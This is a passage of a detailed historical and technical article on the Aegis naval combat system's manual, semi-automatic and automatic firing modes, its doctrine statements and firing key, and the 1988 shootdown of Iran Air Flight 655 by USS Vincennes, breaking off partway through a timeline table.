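# Aegis firing modes and the shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 by USS Vincennes

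## Why Aegis was built and how it came to the Persian Gulf

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in southern Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz and mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter coming to attack them. The ship's computers recorded throughout that the aircraft was climbing and that its transponder was answering with a civilian code.

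Those computers were part of Aegis, the Navy's integrated system of radar, computers, displays and missiles for defending ships, chiefly against air attack. The Navy had developed its older missile systems, Talos, Terrier and Tartar, as separate projects with few connections between them (Watermolen, 2025, *The shield of the fleet*). Meanwhile, the threat from Soviet anti-ship missiles was growing. The danger was that a salvo of many fast missiles, some flying low, would reach an aircraft carrier and its escorts together. *AEGIS* (Flanagan and Luke, 1981) lists five requirements that the Navy had set for an earlier project in 1959 and carried over. The list includes fast reaction, high firepower, resistance to jamming and clutter, constant readiness, and cover for a whole area of sea, but not the ability to tell hostile aircraft from harmless ones.

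Aegis finds targets mainly with its SPY-1A radar. The radar has four fixed, flat antenna faces and steers its beam electronically, so it can search one part of the sky, update a target in another and guide a missile almost simultaneously. It measures range, bearing and altitude, and starts tracking a new contact without waiting for an operator. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) gives its tracking capacity as more than 100 targets at once.

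The radar sends its data to the Command and Decision system, which merges reports from several sensors into one list of tracks, keeps each track's identity and applies rules the crew has entered beforehand. The displays show the result to the officers. The weapons control system works out when to launch and where a missile can meet its target. The ship then guides a Standard missile, the Navy's main anti-aircraft missile, for most of its flight. Near the end, another radar, the illuminator, shines a beam on the target, and the missile homes on the reflection. According to Flanagan and Luke, the radar allowed the whole sequence to run without an operator stepping in, though the crew chose in advance how much of it the computer was allowed to carry out.

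No part of this equipment could recognise an airliner. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the official inquiry, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). He wrote in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that people still had to judge this for themselves. The radar operators on the Vincennes could not even tell how big a contact was.

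The Navy gave the development contract to the electronics company RCA in December 1969 and put the first radar aboard a trials ship, the converted seaplane tender USS Norton Sound, in 1973. On 16 May 1974 the system automatically detected, tracked and intercepted two drones, and by Flanagan and Luke's count it engaged more than 50 further targets in the next six years. These trials tested interception, using targets the Navy had supplied. The first Aegis cruiser, USS Ticonderoga, entered service in 1983 and was off Lebanon by that November. The Vincennes was the third of the class and one of the twelve ships that carried the SPY-1A, the first operational version of the radar according to *AN/SPY-1 Radar*, a reference page from the Washington think tank CSIS.

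### Identification, shared tracks and the combat information center

The crew relied heavily on IFF (identification friend or foe) to sort the tracks. IFF sends a radio query, which an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. The query has several modes, of which I and II are military. Mode III serves both civil and military aircraft, and air traffic controllers assign its four-digit code. Mode C returns the aircraft's altitude. Mode IV is an encrypted military mode, and a valid answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly.

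Answers in the other modes are much weaker evidence of an aircraft's identity. Investigators for the U.S. Department of Defense noted that Iranian military aircraft had answered in Modes I, II and III and had at times flown along airline routes, while some airliners changed their codes as they crossed the Gulf. During fighting in April 1988, Iranian F-4 fighter-bombers had not answered in any mode. A civilian code alone therefore could not establish that an aircraft was civilian. A Mode II answer suggested that it was military, and the ship had intelligence linking code 1100 with Iranian F-14s. On 3 July Aegis automatically queried its tracks once a minute. An operator could also send a query by hand from a separate panel, but the system did not always link the answers on that panel to a track.

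Ships and aircraft shared their tracks over Link 11, a radio data link that carries each contact's position, altitude and identity under a track number. When two ships report the same aircraft under different numbers, their computers match the reports and drop one number, so an aircraft can get a new number mid-engagement, as Flight 655 did. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the American task force from USS Coronado in Bahrain, had equipment that could receive Link 11 but not send on it. It was out of order on 3 July, so he knew the air picture only from his ships' voice reports.

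The crew directed combat from the combat information center (CIC), a darkened room of consoles. Four large screen displays at the front, each 42 inches square, showed the tracks on a flat map. Each console also had a character read-out, a small text display that gave the altitude, speed, range and IFF of the track its operator had selected.

| Position | Work | Reported to |
|---|---|---|
| Commanding officer (Captain William Rogers) | Decided on engagements | Rear Admiral Less, by radio |
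| Tactical action officer | Ran the fight against surface craft; the only person besides the captain with authority to release weapons | The captain |
| Force anti-air warfare officer ("Golf Whiskey") | Sat to the captain's left and advised him on the air picture; also spoke for the ship on the task force's radio net | The captain |
| Anti-air warfare coordinator | Ran the ship's own air battle and, on the captain's release, authorised missile engagements at his console | Golf Whiskey and the captain |
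| Tactical information coordinator | A petty officer who managed track data | The anti-air warfare coordinator, and senior officers over the internal voice net |
| Identification supervisor | A petty officer who queried aircraft by IFF | The anti-air warfare coordinator, and others over the same net |

Rogers had changed the usual arrangement on the way to the Gulf by moving his best air-defence officer, who had five years aboard, to the Golf Whiskey position. On 3 July the anti-air warfare coordinator was a less experienced officer who had not finished the formal qualification. The investigators thought that the change left the coordinator "acting largely as a console operator", and that the radio duties left Golf Whiskey less able to judge a contact for himself. The senior officers heard reports through headphones, over a voice net meant only for the warfare officers. So many other stations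 had joined it that people struggled to get messages across.

### From the Stark to the April fighting

Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980, and from 1984 both attacked merchant ships in the Gulf. In 1987 the United States began to escort Kuwaiti tankers reflagged as American. Iran saw the escorts as a provocation. It laid mines against them and used the Revolutionary Guard's small armed boats to attack other ships.

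But the aircraft that mistakenly hit the American frigate USS Stark on 17 May 1987 was Iraqi. The United States then rewrote its rules of engagement, the orders that say when a commander may use force. Under the new rules, as Crowe summarised them, captains did not have to be shot at before they responded, and they had an unambiguous duty to protect their ships and crews. In September 1987 the Joint Chiefs issued a notice to airmen telling pilots over the Gulf to listen on the distress frequencies and be ready to identify themselves.

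In April 1988 the frigate USS Samuel B. Roberts struck an Iranian mine. The United States retaliated on 18 April by attacking two Iranian oil platforms, and in the fighting that followed American forces sank or badly damaged two Iranian frigates and a missile boat. Eleven F-4s took off from Bandar Abbas that day. One kept closing on the cruiser USS Wainwright after repeated warnings, and the Wainwright fired at and damaged it. Most of the action took place in the waters where the Vincennes would be on 3 July, so a captain who read up on the area would have known that an aircraft from Bandar Abbas had recently ignored warnings and proved hostile.

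President Reagan then widened the rules of engagement again. American ships had been allowed to fire only in self-defence or on signs of hostile intent toward a US Navy ship. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), they could now also engage Iranian warships caught attacking neutral merchant vessels. This led to more gunfights between American ships and the Revolutionary Guard's boats.

The rules in force that summer required a captain to positively identify an aircraft before declaring it hostile and engaging it, unless it showed hostile intent or committed a hostile act. This exception was broad because a captain had to infer intent from course, speed, altitude and silence. He was to warn the aircraft by radio first and, if it did not answer, draw its attention by steps such as locking on with fire-control radar or firing flares or warning shots. If it still closed and he judged an attack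 imminent, he was to act. A standing order from the regional command read, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

Two further instructions made normal behaviour by an aircraft from Iran weak evidence of innocence. An order of May 1988 told ships to label all tracks that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy", whatever else was known about them. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, said in his endorsement of the inquiry that he would have the word "all" corrected. An older supplement to the rules named suicide attack as the most serious threat and warned that it would most likely come from a craft that behaved normally until the last moment. The radar warning was also of little use with airliners, because they do not normally carry a receiver that would detect it.

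### An open-ocean ship in a crowded gulf

The Vincennes received orders to the Gulf on 20 April, two days after the fighting, and sailed from San Diego on the 25th. Cox relates that the Secretary of Defense approved the deployment over the objection of Admiral Carlisle Trost, the Navy's most senior officer. No Aegis cruiser had operated in the Gulf's confined waters before. Iran had fired ten Silkworm anti-ship missiles at Kuwait and had built seven more launch sites around the Strait of Hormuz. A Silkworm can be launched at a few minutes' notice and reaches its target in seconds. Crowe defended the deployment because he considered an Aegis cruiser the Navy's most capable ship against the Silkworm. He was surely right about that, since Aegis was built to defend against fast missiles that arrive with almost no warning.

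But most of the ship's work in the Gulf was watching ordinary air traffic. Investigators for the U.S. Department of Defense counted 18 civil air routes covering at least half of the Gulf's navigable water, 12 of them across its southern part and the Strait of Hormuz. In the week ending 13 July, after the shootdown, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one control centre in Oman. Bandar Abbas was the only active airfield in the southern Gulf region that Iranian airliners and military aircraft shared. It had ten airline departures scheduled for 3 July.

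Between 2 June and 2 July, American ships issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial flights. Most airliners were easy to recognise because they flew high and stayed away from Iran. A short flight out of Bandar Abbas was harder to recognise because it came from a belligerent's military airfield and was still low when it reached the ships. On 3 July the Vincennes detected Flight 655 over the runway, 47 nautical miles away. An aircraft at 380 knots covers that distance in under seven and a half minutes, so the radar's long range gave the crew very little of the extra time it would have given them in mid-ocean.

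The investigators concluded that the Navy had designed its tools for separating friendly from hostile aircraft mainly for the open ocean, and that its weapons could often react faster than its sensors could evaluate. Each ship had only one VHF radio, tuned to the international distress frequency, and retuning it to air traffic control could take more than an hour. The task force first sent its ships airline timetables on 28 June, five days before the shootdown. Obeying a challenge could also endanger an airliner. On 8 June, a British Airways flight coming in to land at Dubai obeyed an order from the frigate USS Halyburton to turn, and nearly collided with another airliner. Dubai's controllers protested formally and the American embassy apologised.

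The crew's training left the same gap. Because the Vincennes departed in a hurry, it missed two exercises that ships bound for the Gulf normally took part in. It trained instead for four days off the Philippines, where 17 American aircraft made a mock attack amid normal air traffic. The exercise resembled the Gulf in that respect, but the crew separated friend from foe mainly by Mode IV, which no airliner carries.

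### The F-14s and the 4 July warning

On 25 June Iran moved F-14s from Bushehr, farther up the Gulf, to Bandar Abbas. The inquiry put the number at one to three; Cox says three. At least one flew a patrol every day until 2 July. American ships challenged no Iranian F-14s between 2 and 17 June, but challenged seven from then until 2 July.

The threat an F-14 posed to a cruiser was uncertain. The United States had sold F-14s to the Shah's government as interceptors, without the means to attack ships. Iran had adapted other American aircraft to carry weapons they were not designed for, and US analysts thought it might have done the same with the F-14, but Cox writes that there was no intelligence that it had. The task force's message of 26 June described the F-14s as an increased threat to allied aircraft, while the warnings of 18 and 20 June about attacks on ships had chiefly concerned the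 F-4s.

Iraq had stepped up its air strikes on Iranian oil facilities and shipping, and the task force told its ships to expect the Revolutionary Guard to retaliate by attacking merchant ships over the 4 July weekend. Crowe wrote that the Navy also had word of "some type of unusual assault" that weekend. He added that American and Muslim holidays inevitably produced such reports, which suggests that the warning was less remarkable than it may have seemed to a crew new to combat and five weeks into its first Gulf deployment. How the warning affected the crew's judgement became part of the later dispute over expectation.

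On 2 July the cruiser USS Halsey warned off two Iranian aircraft near the strait, and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery fired warning shots at gunboats attacking a Danish merchant ship, the Karama Maersk. The Vincennes returned to the Gulf from Fujairah the same day.

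## How Aegis divides firing authority between crew and computer

When an Aegis ship engages an aircraft or missile, the crew and the computers share eight steps: detecting the target, tracking it, identifying it, evaluating the threat, pairing the target with a weapon, assigning an illuminator, launching the missile and assessing the result. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for combat system manuals, groups these functions a little differently but keeps the same order.

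The computers detect and track targets in every mode. The modes differ in how many later steps the crew hands over to the computers, which can include the launch.

### Manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes

The fullest public description of the modes is in Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons. Scharre had earlier led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on such weapons. He visited the Navy's Aegis school at Dahlgren, Virginia, where its commander, Captain Pete Galluch, explained the system and had sailors demonstrate it in a simulator.

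Scharre lists four Aegis settings. In manual, operators engage a track themselves. In Semi-Auto, the computer generates part of the firing solution (the launch time and intercept point), but an operator makes the final decision. In Auto SM ("SM" presumably stands for Standard missile), the computer does more of the preparation, but despite the "Auto" in its name, a person must still take a positive action before the ship fires. Auto-Special is the only setting in which the computer fires without further authorisation at any track that meets the conditions, though a person can still intervene.

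Auto SM is therefore a second semi-automatic mode, and Auto-Special is the automatic one. If the crew does nothing, only Auto-Special launches the missile.

Scharre does not specify which preparatory steps the computer takes over in Semi-Auto and which it takes over only in Auto SM, so the two modes share a column below. The middle rows are partly inferred from his description and from the console actions that the Vincennes's computers recorded.

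| Step | Manual mode | Semi-automatic mode (Semi-Auto, Auto SM) | Automatic mode (Auto-Special) | How a person can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Computer | Computer | Computer | Only indirectly, through the radar's settings |
| Track | Computer | Computer | Computer | Drop the track |
| Identify | Operators, with help from IFF queries and identification rules | Same | Same, but the computer may act on the label at once | Change the track's identity |
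| Evaluate the threat | Officers, with help from computer alerts | Same | Computer, by testing the track against the crew's rule | Change the identity or switch off the rule |
| Pair with a weapon | Operator selects the weapon | Computer prepares some or all of this | Computer | Cancel the engagement |
| Assign an illuminator | Operator requests it, with authorisation | Computer prepares some or all of this | Computer | Withhold authorisation; in automatic mode, order hold fire |
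| Launch | Operator, once the captain or tactical action officer releases weapons | Same | Computer | Do not press the button; in automatic mode, order hold fire or turn off the firing key |
| Assess | Crew, from the radar picture | Same | Same | Withhold a second missile, or destroy the first in flight |

Singer's widely available essay *In the Loop?* (2009) gives a conflicting list of four modes: Semi-Automatic, Automatic Special, Automatic and Casualty. The list has no manual mode. In Singer's Automatic Special mode, the crew sets priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and the computer decides how to carry them out. In his Casualty mode, the system does whatever it calculates will keep the ship from being hit.

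Scharre's list is more likely to be right, since he got it from the head of the Aegis school and watched sailors fire in each setting, while Singer gives no source in his essay. Singer's fourth mode may be a misunderstanding. In the Navy, "casualty" often means broken equipment. The specification *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* requires manuals to cover manual, semi-automatic and automatic pairing of threats with weapons, and then pairing "under casualty conditions". Someone retelling this could have mistaken a chapter on fighting with damaged equipment for a separate mode.

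Scharre describes Aegis almost thirty years after the shootdown, when the Navy had already upgraded it several times. Some of his account certainly applies to 1988, because Flanagan and Luke's 1981 description already has the crew choosing automation in advance. For the Vincennes itself, the U.S. Department of Defense documented several kinds of doctrine statement, the limits on who could release weapons, the console steps before a launch and the turning of a firing key. It also reported that the missile system operator could not get an illuminator assigned until the anti-air warfare coordinator had completed his authorisation. Auto SM, the formal review of doctrine before a deployment and the button that destroys a missile in flight come from Scharre's account, and the Vincennes may not have had them in the same form.

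Writers on autonomous weapons usually describe such arrangements as having a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". As Work (2021) defines the terms in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, a system with a human in the loop performs a task and then waits for the user to act before it continues. With a human on the loop, the system can sense, decide and act by itself while a person supervises and can abort. By these definitions, the manual and semi-automatic modes keep a human in the loop, and the automatic mode puts one on the loop. The terms specify who has to act but not how well informed that person is, so an officer who fires because of a mistaken report is still in the loop. Singer argues that people in the loop have in practice held only a veto, which they were unwilling to use against a computer. Strictly, though, only automatic mode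 limits a person to a veto, because in semi-automatic mode no missile launches unless somebody acts. US policy does not require either arrangement, and Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that officials often cite a human-in-the-loop rule that does not exist.

### Doctrine statements

Crews instruct the computer in advance by entering doctrine statements. According to the Navy training text *Fire Control Systems*, these statements define automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions, and operators use them to control the radar, the weapons control system, and Command and Decision. The conditions are based on the system's data about a track, such as its range, altitude, speed, heading and identity. The actions can be anything from a console warning to a missile launch.

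(Navy documents also use "doctrine" in its ordinary sense. The Vincennes's Battle Doctrine was a written instruction of 1985, which Captain Rogers modified with his own standing orders in January 1988.)

The inquiry by the U.S. Department of Defense lists real examples from the Vincennes, none of which could launch anything:

- An IFF interrogation statement produced the system's automatic queries, which went to radar tracks more than 5 nautical miles away in Modes I, II, III and C.
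- An identification statement with the name HIFASTTHR, apparently short for "high fast threat", relabelled unknown aircraft as assumed enemies. It applied from 30 miles outward and from 55,000 feet upward, to tracks flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. The released text withholds the upper limits of range and altitude.
- Two alert statements warned an operator of inbound aircraft, one at 45 to 55 miles and the other at 15 to 30 miles.
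- Two more alert statements covered surface craft and also tested how close the craft would come. One gave a warning if a vessel 5 to 15 miles away was on course to pass within 2 miles.
- A radar statement set high power from roughly west through north to east, the side facing Iran, and low power elsewhere.

A mistake could do much more harm under some of these rules than others. If an alert goes off for an airliner, an operator only has to glance at it. The identification statement is riskier because it changes a label that other people and rules rely on, but it is deliberately narrow, because no ordinary airliner flies at 1,150 knots above 55,000 feet.

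An engagement statement tests the same kind of facts and then starts an engagement in one of the automated modes. Galluch told Scharre that crews can mix these modes. One statement might use Auto SM against aircraft, while another uses Auto-Special against cruise missiles, which give less warning. The ship as a whole is then in no single mode, so which statements are active and what they test matter more than which mode is "on".

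Statements can also act on each other's results. If an identification statement labels a track as an assumed enemy and an engagement statement fires at assumed enemies, the computer can label the track and then fire at it without anyone looking at it in between. Galluch said that crews test how their statements overlap before relying on them, presumably to catch such combinations.

### One rule and two tracks

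The conditions in real engagement statements are secret, but an invented one for use against low-flying missiles might read:

> If an air track is within 15 nautical miles, below 500 feet, faster than 500 knots, on course to pass within 2 miles of the ship, and identified as "hostile" or "unknown assumed enemy", then engage it with a Standard missile in automatic mode.

Suppose the ship is tracking an anti-ship missile just above the waves and an airliner climbing out of Bandar Abbas, both 12 miles away. The airliner is labeled "unknown assumed enemy," like every other track from Iran.

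| Condition | Missile | Airliner |
|---|---|---|
| Within 15 miles | 12 miles: met | 12 miles: met |
| Below 500 feet | 50 feet: met | 12,000 feet: not met |
| Faster than 500 knots | 600 knots: met | 383 knots: not met |
| Passing within 2 miles | Met | Met |
| Identity | Unknown assumed enemy: met | Unknown assumed enemy: met |
| Result | Computer fires | Computer does nothing |

The rule excludes the airliner because of its altitude and speed. The identity condition looks like the main safeguard but does not protect the airliner.

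Now suppose the captain also wants protection from fighters, so he raises the altitude limit to 15,000 feet and lowers the minimum speed to 350 knots. The airliner meets all five conditions and the computer fires. The rule doesn't check whether the aircraft is climbing or whether its transponder is replying with a civilian code. The crew could add an exception for aircraft that reply only in Mode III, which would save the airliner but also let through any attacker using a civilian code. Even the original, narrower rule could fire on a friendly jet returning low and fast with a failed transponder, if the system had labelled it an assumed enemy.

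Scharre argues that under well-crafted doctrine, Aegis should not have fired on Flight 655, since the aircraft was answering IFF and flying a commercial route. That is true of a rule written to stop missiles. For a rule written to stop fighters from Bandar Abbas, the crew would have had to decide beforehand how much to trust a civilian IFF code, which was a hard question for everyone in the Gulf in 1988.

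### Who controls the rules, and the firing key

According to Galluch, work on doctrine starts months before a deployment. The officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis form a review board, which considers the ship's expected missions, the intelligence and the region, and recommends doctrine statements to the captain. He approves them singly or in packages. Only the captain can activate weapons doctrine, though he may delegate this in writing to the tactical action officer on watch.

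The Vincennes limited the release of weapons to the same two officers, and Rogers's standing orders expressly withheld that authority from those on force-wide duties, such as Golf Whiskey. But releasing a weapon at one target differs from activating a rule under which Aegis may fire at many, and only Scharre's later account describes who may activate such a rule.

Once the ship arrives in its operating area, the crew tests its statements against the real surroundings to see whether anything there would trigger them in peacetime. The fire inhibit switch, a hardware control with a removable key, makes this test safe. A red light comes on when a sailor inserts the key. Turning the key to the right changes the light to green and makes the weapons live. In every mode, including automatic, no voltage can reach the weapons while the light is red or the key is out, regardless of any software command.

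The Vincennes also had a firing key. The ship's data tapes show that somebody turned it seconds before the launch and that the system then sent alerts about upgrading the forward and after launchers. The coloured lights and the cut-out description come from Scharre's visit.

Scharre watched sailors in the simulator activate Auto-Special with the key still on red. When a simulated threat appeared, Galluch ordered the tactical action officer to turn the key to green, the computer fired, and the officer immediately turned the key back to red. A person therefore had to act before the launch, even though the mode formally required nobody to. In another run, the sailors destroyed their own missile in flight. The demonstration involved one expected target, however. A crew that expects missiles from several directions without warning has to leave the key on green, or the automatic mode gives it no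 protection.

The Navy later made this trade-off part of fleet-wide rules called weapon postures. According to *Weapon Systems Postures Purpose*, a slide from a course for naval officers, the Navy introduced them because of an accident aboard the aircraft carrier USS Saratoga. In the most restrictive, *Weapon Posture 3*, the captain keeps custody of the firing devices, the crew locks up the ammunition, and the ship may need several hours to return to readiness. In *Weapon Posture 1*, the firing devices are in place and the captain may allow the system to track and engage automatically, but operators must still take some action before any weapon can fire.

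The course material acknowledges limits to these rules, noting that the fleet had more than 15 major weapons accidents or incidents after the postures were introduced. Another slide, *Weapon Postures & ROE*, warns that the postures may impede a ship's ability to defend itself and leaves the captain to decide when to raise readiness.

### How many seconds the crew has

A target's time to reach the ship in seconds is 3,600 times its distance in nautical miles divided by its speed in knots. A sea-skimming missile may stay below the radar's horizon until it is about 15 nautical miles away. It then arrives in 90 seconds at 600 knots, or about 33 seconds at 1,650 knots. An airliner at 383 knots takes about 94 seconds to cover 10 nautical miles and 141 seconds to cover 15.

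The crew has to use part of this time to launch. In Scharre's rough timing of the demonstrations, a manual shot took well under a minute, Semi-Auto took less than half as long, and Auto-Special took only a few seconds. If we assume these times were 45, 20 and 5 seconds, targets that started 15 miles away would be at the following distances when the ship's missile leaves.

| Time to launch | Missile at 600 knots | Missile at 1,650 knots | Airliner at 383 knots |
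|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds (automatic) | 14.2 miles | 12.7 miles | 14.5 miles |
| 20 seconds (semi-automatic) | 11.7 miles | 5.8 miles | 12.9 miles |
| 45 seconds (manual) | 7.5 miles | Has already hit the ship | 10.2 miles |

The ship's own missile also needs time to fly out. If its average speed is about the same as the target's, the two meet halfway. A semi-automatic shot fired after 20 seconds would therefore meet the 1,650-knot missile 2.9 miles from the ship, about six seconds before impact, leaving no time for another shot if it missed. Crews prefer to shoot, look at the result and shoot again if necessary, but the National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) found that some anti-ship missiles were designed to leave time for only one defensive launch.

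These launch times are optimistic, because in the simulator the instructors supplied a single track and everybody knew it was a target. A crew at sea first has to decide what it is looking at. Calfee and Rowe (2004), in *Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense*, interviewed five experienced air-defence specialists to build a computer model of an Aegis cruiser's crew. Following the experts' suggestions, they gave a cautious decision-maker up to 30 seconds to decide, a balanced one up to 20 and an aggressive one up to 10. These limits are estimates rather than combat measurements, but if they are roughly right, one cautious decision could use up almost all of the 33 seconds against the fast missile.

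An aircraft can attack a ship from a distance, so the crew has a different deadline and must act before the aircraft can release a weapon. If officers fear an attack from 10 miles away and start deciding when the aircraft is at 20, they have about 94 seconds. That is short for people in a gun battle, but it is enough time to read the altitude twice, repeat an IFF query or ask another ship. Automatic fire would save perhaps 40 seconds on the launch, but it would not identify the aircraft, and it would take away time the crew could use to do so.

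A missile skimming the waves at 1,650 knots is the opposite case. No airliner flies that low and fast, so the missile's speed and height identify it, and the crew hardly has time to do anything but fire. The calculation therefore supports automatic fire at tracks that move like missiles, but gives little support for it when tracks move like airliners, even if some of them may be fighters.

### Saturation against mistaken fire

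Galluch told Scharre that he could handle one or two threats in manual mode. He worried about the ship having to control fighters, fight patrol boats, launch its helicopter and face cruise missiles from several directions, all at once. Only ten or twelve people are on watch, and they can miss things. Crews therefore keep a separate group of statements for "saturation", when the number of incoming threats could overwhelm them, and can activate it with one button.

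The number of incoming missiles matters as much as their speed. If eight missiles appear together at 15 miles and 600 knots, and a crew in semi-automatic mode spends 20 seconds on each in turn, it launches at only four before the rest arrive. At 5 seconds each, the computer could launch at all eight in 40 seconds. A real crew would share some of the work, and launchers and illuminators would also limit a real ship, but the difference between the modes is large. Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, likewise describes the automatic modes of Aegis and the Army's Patriot missile system as a way to cope with raids that would overwhelm human operators.

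The computer fires on whatever matches the rule, including friendly forces and civilians. Calfee and Rowe accept that missiles have become too fast for crews to communicate and react correctly, but they think fully automating air defence would be dangerous because geography and tactical conditions vary so much. They also cite research in which naval officers classified contacts by comparing them with familiar patterns built from 22 factors, including flight profile, point of origin and intelligence. A rule could in principle test many of these factors, but its author would have to foresee how they combine. An officer can notice something the rule's author left out, but he can also match an innocent aircraft to the wrong pattern.

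A target's identity is especially hard to test. The Los Angeles Times' *Beyond Visual Range* (July 1988) pointed out that IFF can at best establish that a target is friendly. A missing or unclear reply does not prove that it is an enemy. Representative Denny Smith, a former Air Force pilot and frequent critic of Aegis, told the paper that the only certain way to identify a target was to send fighter pilots to look at it. A doctrine statement cannot do that, and a ship with only a minute or two usually can't either.

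Work adds that weapons that select their own targets are more likely to hit the wrong ones than weapons whose targets a person has chosen. He considers it important that Aegis can return quickly to human control, especially when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace. But a supervisor can take back control only if he notices the mistake in time. In Scharre's demonstration, the missile launched within a few seconds of the key being turned, which is hardly long enough to check one altitude. Most chances to prevent a mistaken launch come before the crew activates the rule.

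### Judgement exercised in advance

With automatic fire, the captain thus still makes the decision, but he makes it earlier. When he activates an engagement statement, he decides about a whole class of targets before he has seen any of them. Scharre describes this as the captain delegating his own decisions in advance. He contrasts it with the Patriot of 2003, whose crews chose among a handful of modes with rules that others had written years earlier.

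Writing firing rules in advance has advantages. Officers in port can debate a rule, test it and check how it would treat an airliner, without the pressure of combat. An exception for civil aircraft that they write calmly still applies later, when the crew is frightened. The computer will also read a track's altitude correctly every time, provided the rule includes an altitude test.

The disadvantage of writing doctrine in advance is that the crew has to guess what the ship will meet. By Galluch's standard they should have months to prepare, but the Vincennes left for the Gulf in a hurry. The inquiry does not link the ship's doctrine statements to this haste, but a crew that leaves in a hurry has less time to learn what ordinary traffic looks like and write rules around it.

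*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that designers make the important choices even earlier, because the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. This is only partly true of Aegis, whose crews can rewrite their rules for each deployment and switch them off in seconds. But the rules can test only what the system records about a track, and in 1988 no sensor on the ship could identify a track as an airliner.

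A captain can judge only at sea whether the situation has become bad enough to activate the automatic rules. Galluch said he was comfortable sailing for months without any active doctrine, as long as he had it tested and ready. A captain who activates it during a fight has to rely on the same displays and spoken reports he would use to order a single shot.

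## 3 July 1988 from take-off to missile impact

The Vincennes was already firing at gunboats when Flight 655 took off. Times below are in Greenwich time, which naval messages mark with a Z. Iran was three and a half hours ahead, so the take-off from Bandar Abbas at 0647Z was at 10:17 a.m. local time. Distances are in nautical miles.

### The gunboat fight

At about 0330Z the crew of the frigate Elmer Montgomery saw seven Revolutionary Guard boats, with manned machine guns and rocket launchers, approaching a Pakistani merchant ship. More arrived, until there were 13 in three groups. Shortly after 0400Z the frigate's crew heard the boat crews questioning merchant ships by radio, and then five to seven explosions to the north, although no merchant ship asked for help. The American destroyer squadron commander sent the Vincennes to investigate, and its helicopter went ahead to watch the boats.

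At 0615Z the helicopter's crew reported that one group of boats had fired on them, after seeing small flashes and puffs of smoke about 100 yards away. Cox describes it as ten rounds of machine-gun fire ahead of the helicopter, probably meant as a warning. Rogers headed for the boats at high speed and took the Montgomery under his command on the way. Two groups came within about 4 miles of the Vincennes. At 0639Z he asked for permission to open fire. Rear Admiral Less first asked whether the boats were leaving, and the Vincennes replied that they were closing. Permission came at 0641Z, and both ships opened fire at 0643Z. During the fight the Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters, which the Navy did not at first admit.

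The shooting continued throughout Flight 655's time in the air. At 0649Z the Vincennes engaged another group of boats, and a minute later a round jammed in her forward gun, leaving only the after gun able to fire. To keep it pointed at the nearest boats, the tactical action officer turned the ship with 30 degrees of rudder at 30 knots. Books and loose equipment fell from the desks and consoles in the CIC, and the lights in the large screen displays flickered. Cox writes that film shot by a Navy camera team aboard shows cheering, shouting and considerable confusion. The Vincennes ceased fire at 0703Z after firing 72 rounds.

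### The airliner

The Airbus had flown in from Tehran that morning. It left Bandar Abbas with 274 passengers, 65 of them children or infants, and a crew of 16. The captain, Mohsen Rezaian, had flown 7,000 hours. Controllers cleared him to Dubai at 14,000 feet along airway Amber 59 and assigned him Mode III code 6760, but nobody in the tower told him that ships were fighting under his route. He switched the transponder on before take-off, and the tower read the code correctly. The airway was 20 miles wide over that part of the Gulf, and the aircraft stayed inside it, a little over 3 miles west of the centre line.

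Flight 655 was scheduled to leave at 0620Z and took off 27 minutes late. Iran later sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, and argued in its written case, *Case Concerning the Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988* (1990), that the delay should not have misled anyone. The Vincennes had the timetable aboard, no other flight was due to cross the Gulf from Bandar Abbas early that morning, and the scheduled crossing lasted until 0715Z. That is a fair reading of the timetable, but it would have helped the crew only if someone had noticed that the 0620Z flight had not yet passed over.

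### Seven minutes on tape

The ship's magnetic tapes preserved data from the radar, the Command and Decision system and the weapons control computers. Navy analysts in Dahlgren recovered almost all of it. They could not extract data from the display system, so there is no record of what Rogers, Golf Whiskey or the tactical action officer did at their consoles. Investigators for the U.S. Department of Defense combined the tapes with radio recordings, logs and testimony into a timeline, and had to estimate the times of some spoken reports.

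The tapes contain two separate measurements of the airliner's height, one from the ship's radar and one from the aircraft's own transponder, and both rose steadily. Witnesses on the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles to the north-east, also described a climbing aircraft with a Mode III code. Iran distrusted much of the American report but reported the same code and climb.

The crew had about seven minutes after first detecting Flight 655. General Crist counted 7 minutes 5 seconds from detection to the decision to fire. The investigators' timeline gives 7 minutes 8 seconds from detection to impact, but the impact came 38 seconds after the decision, so one of these figures must be wrong by about half a minute.

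The investigators estimated that Rogers first heard of a possible threat 3 minutes 40 seconds before he decided to fire. Crist put the interval at "some four minutes" and Admiral Crowe at less than five. According to Crist, Rogers had less than one minute to make the final decision as the aircraft neared 10 miles.

The table compares the recorded data with what people said at the time or remembered afterwards. Throughout, the computers recorded a Mode III identification, code 6760, and no Mode II.

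| Time | Recorded by the ship | Reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 0647Z | 47 miles, 900 feet | Mode III code 6675, according to the identification supervisor and an air controller |
| 0648Z | 44 miles, 2,500 feet, 232 knots | About 10,000 feet and 400 knots, according to an officer on the Sides |
| 0649Z | About 40 miles, 4,000 feet, 303 knots (figures from the ship's radio warning) | 9,800 feet at 38 to 40 miles, according to Golf Whiskey |
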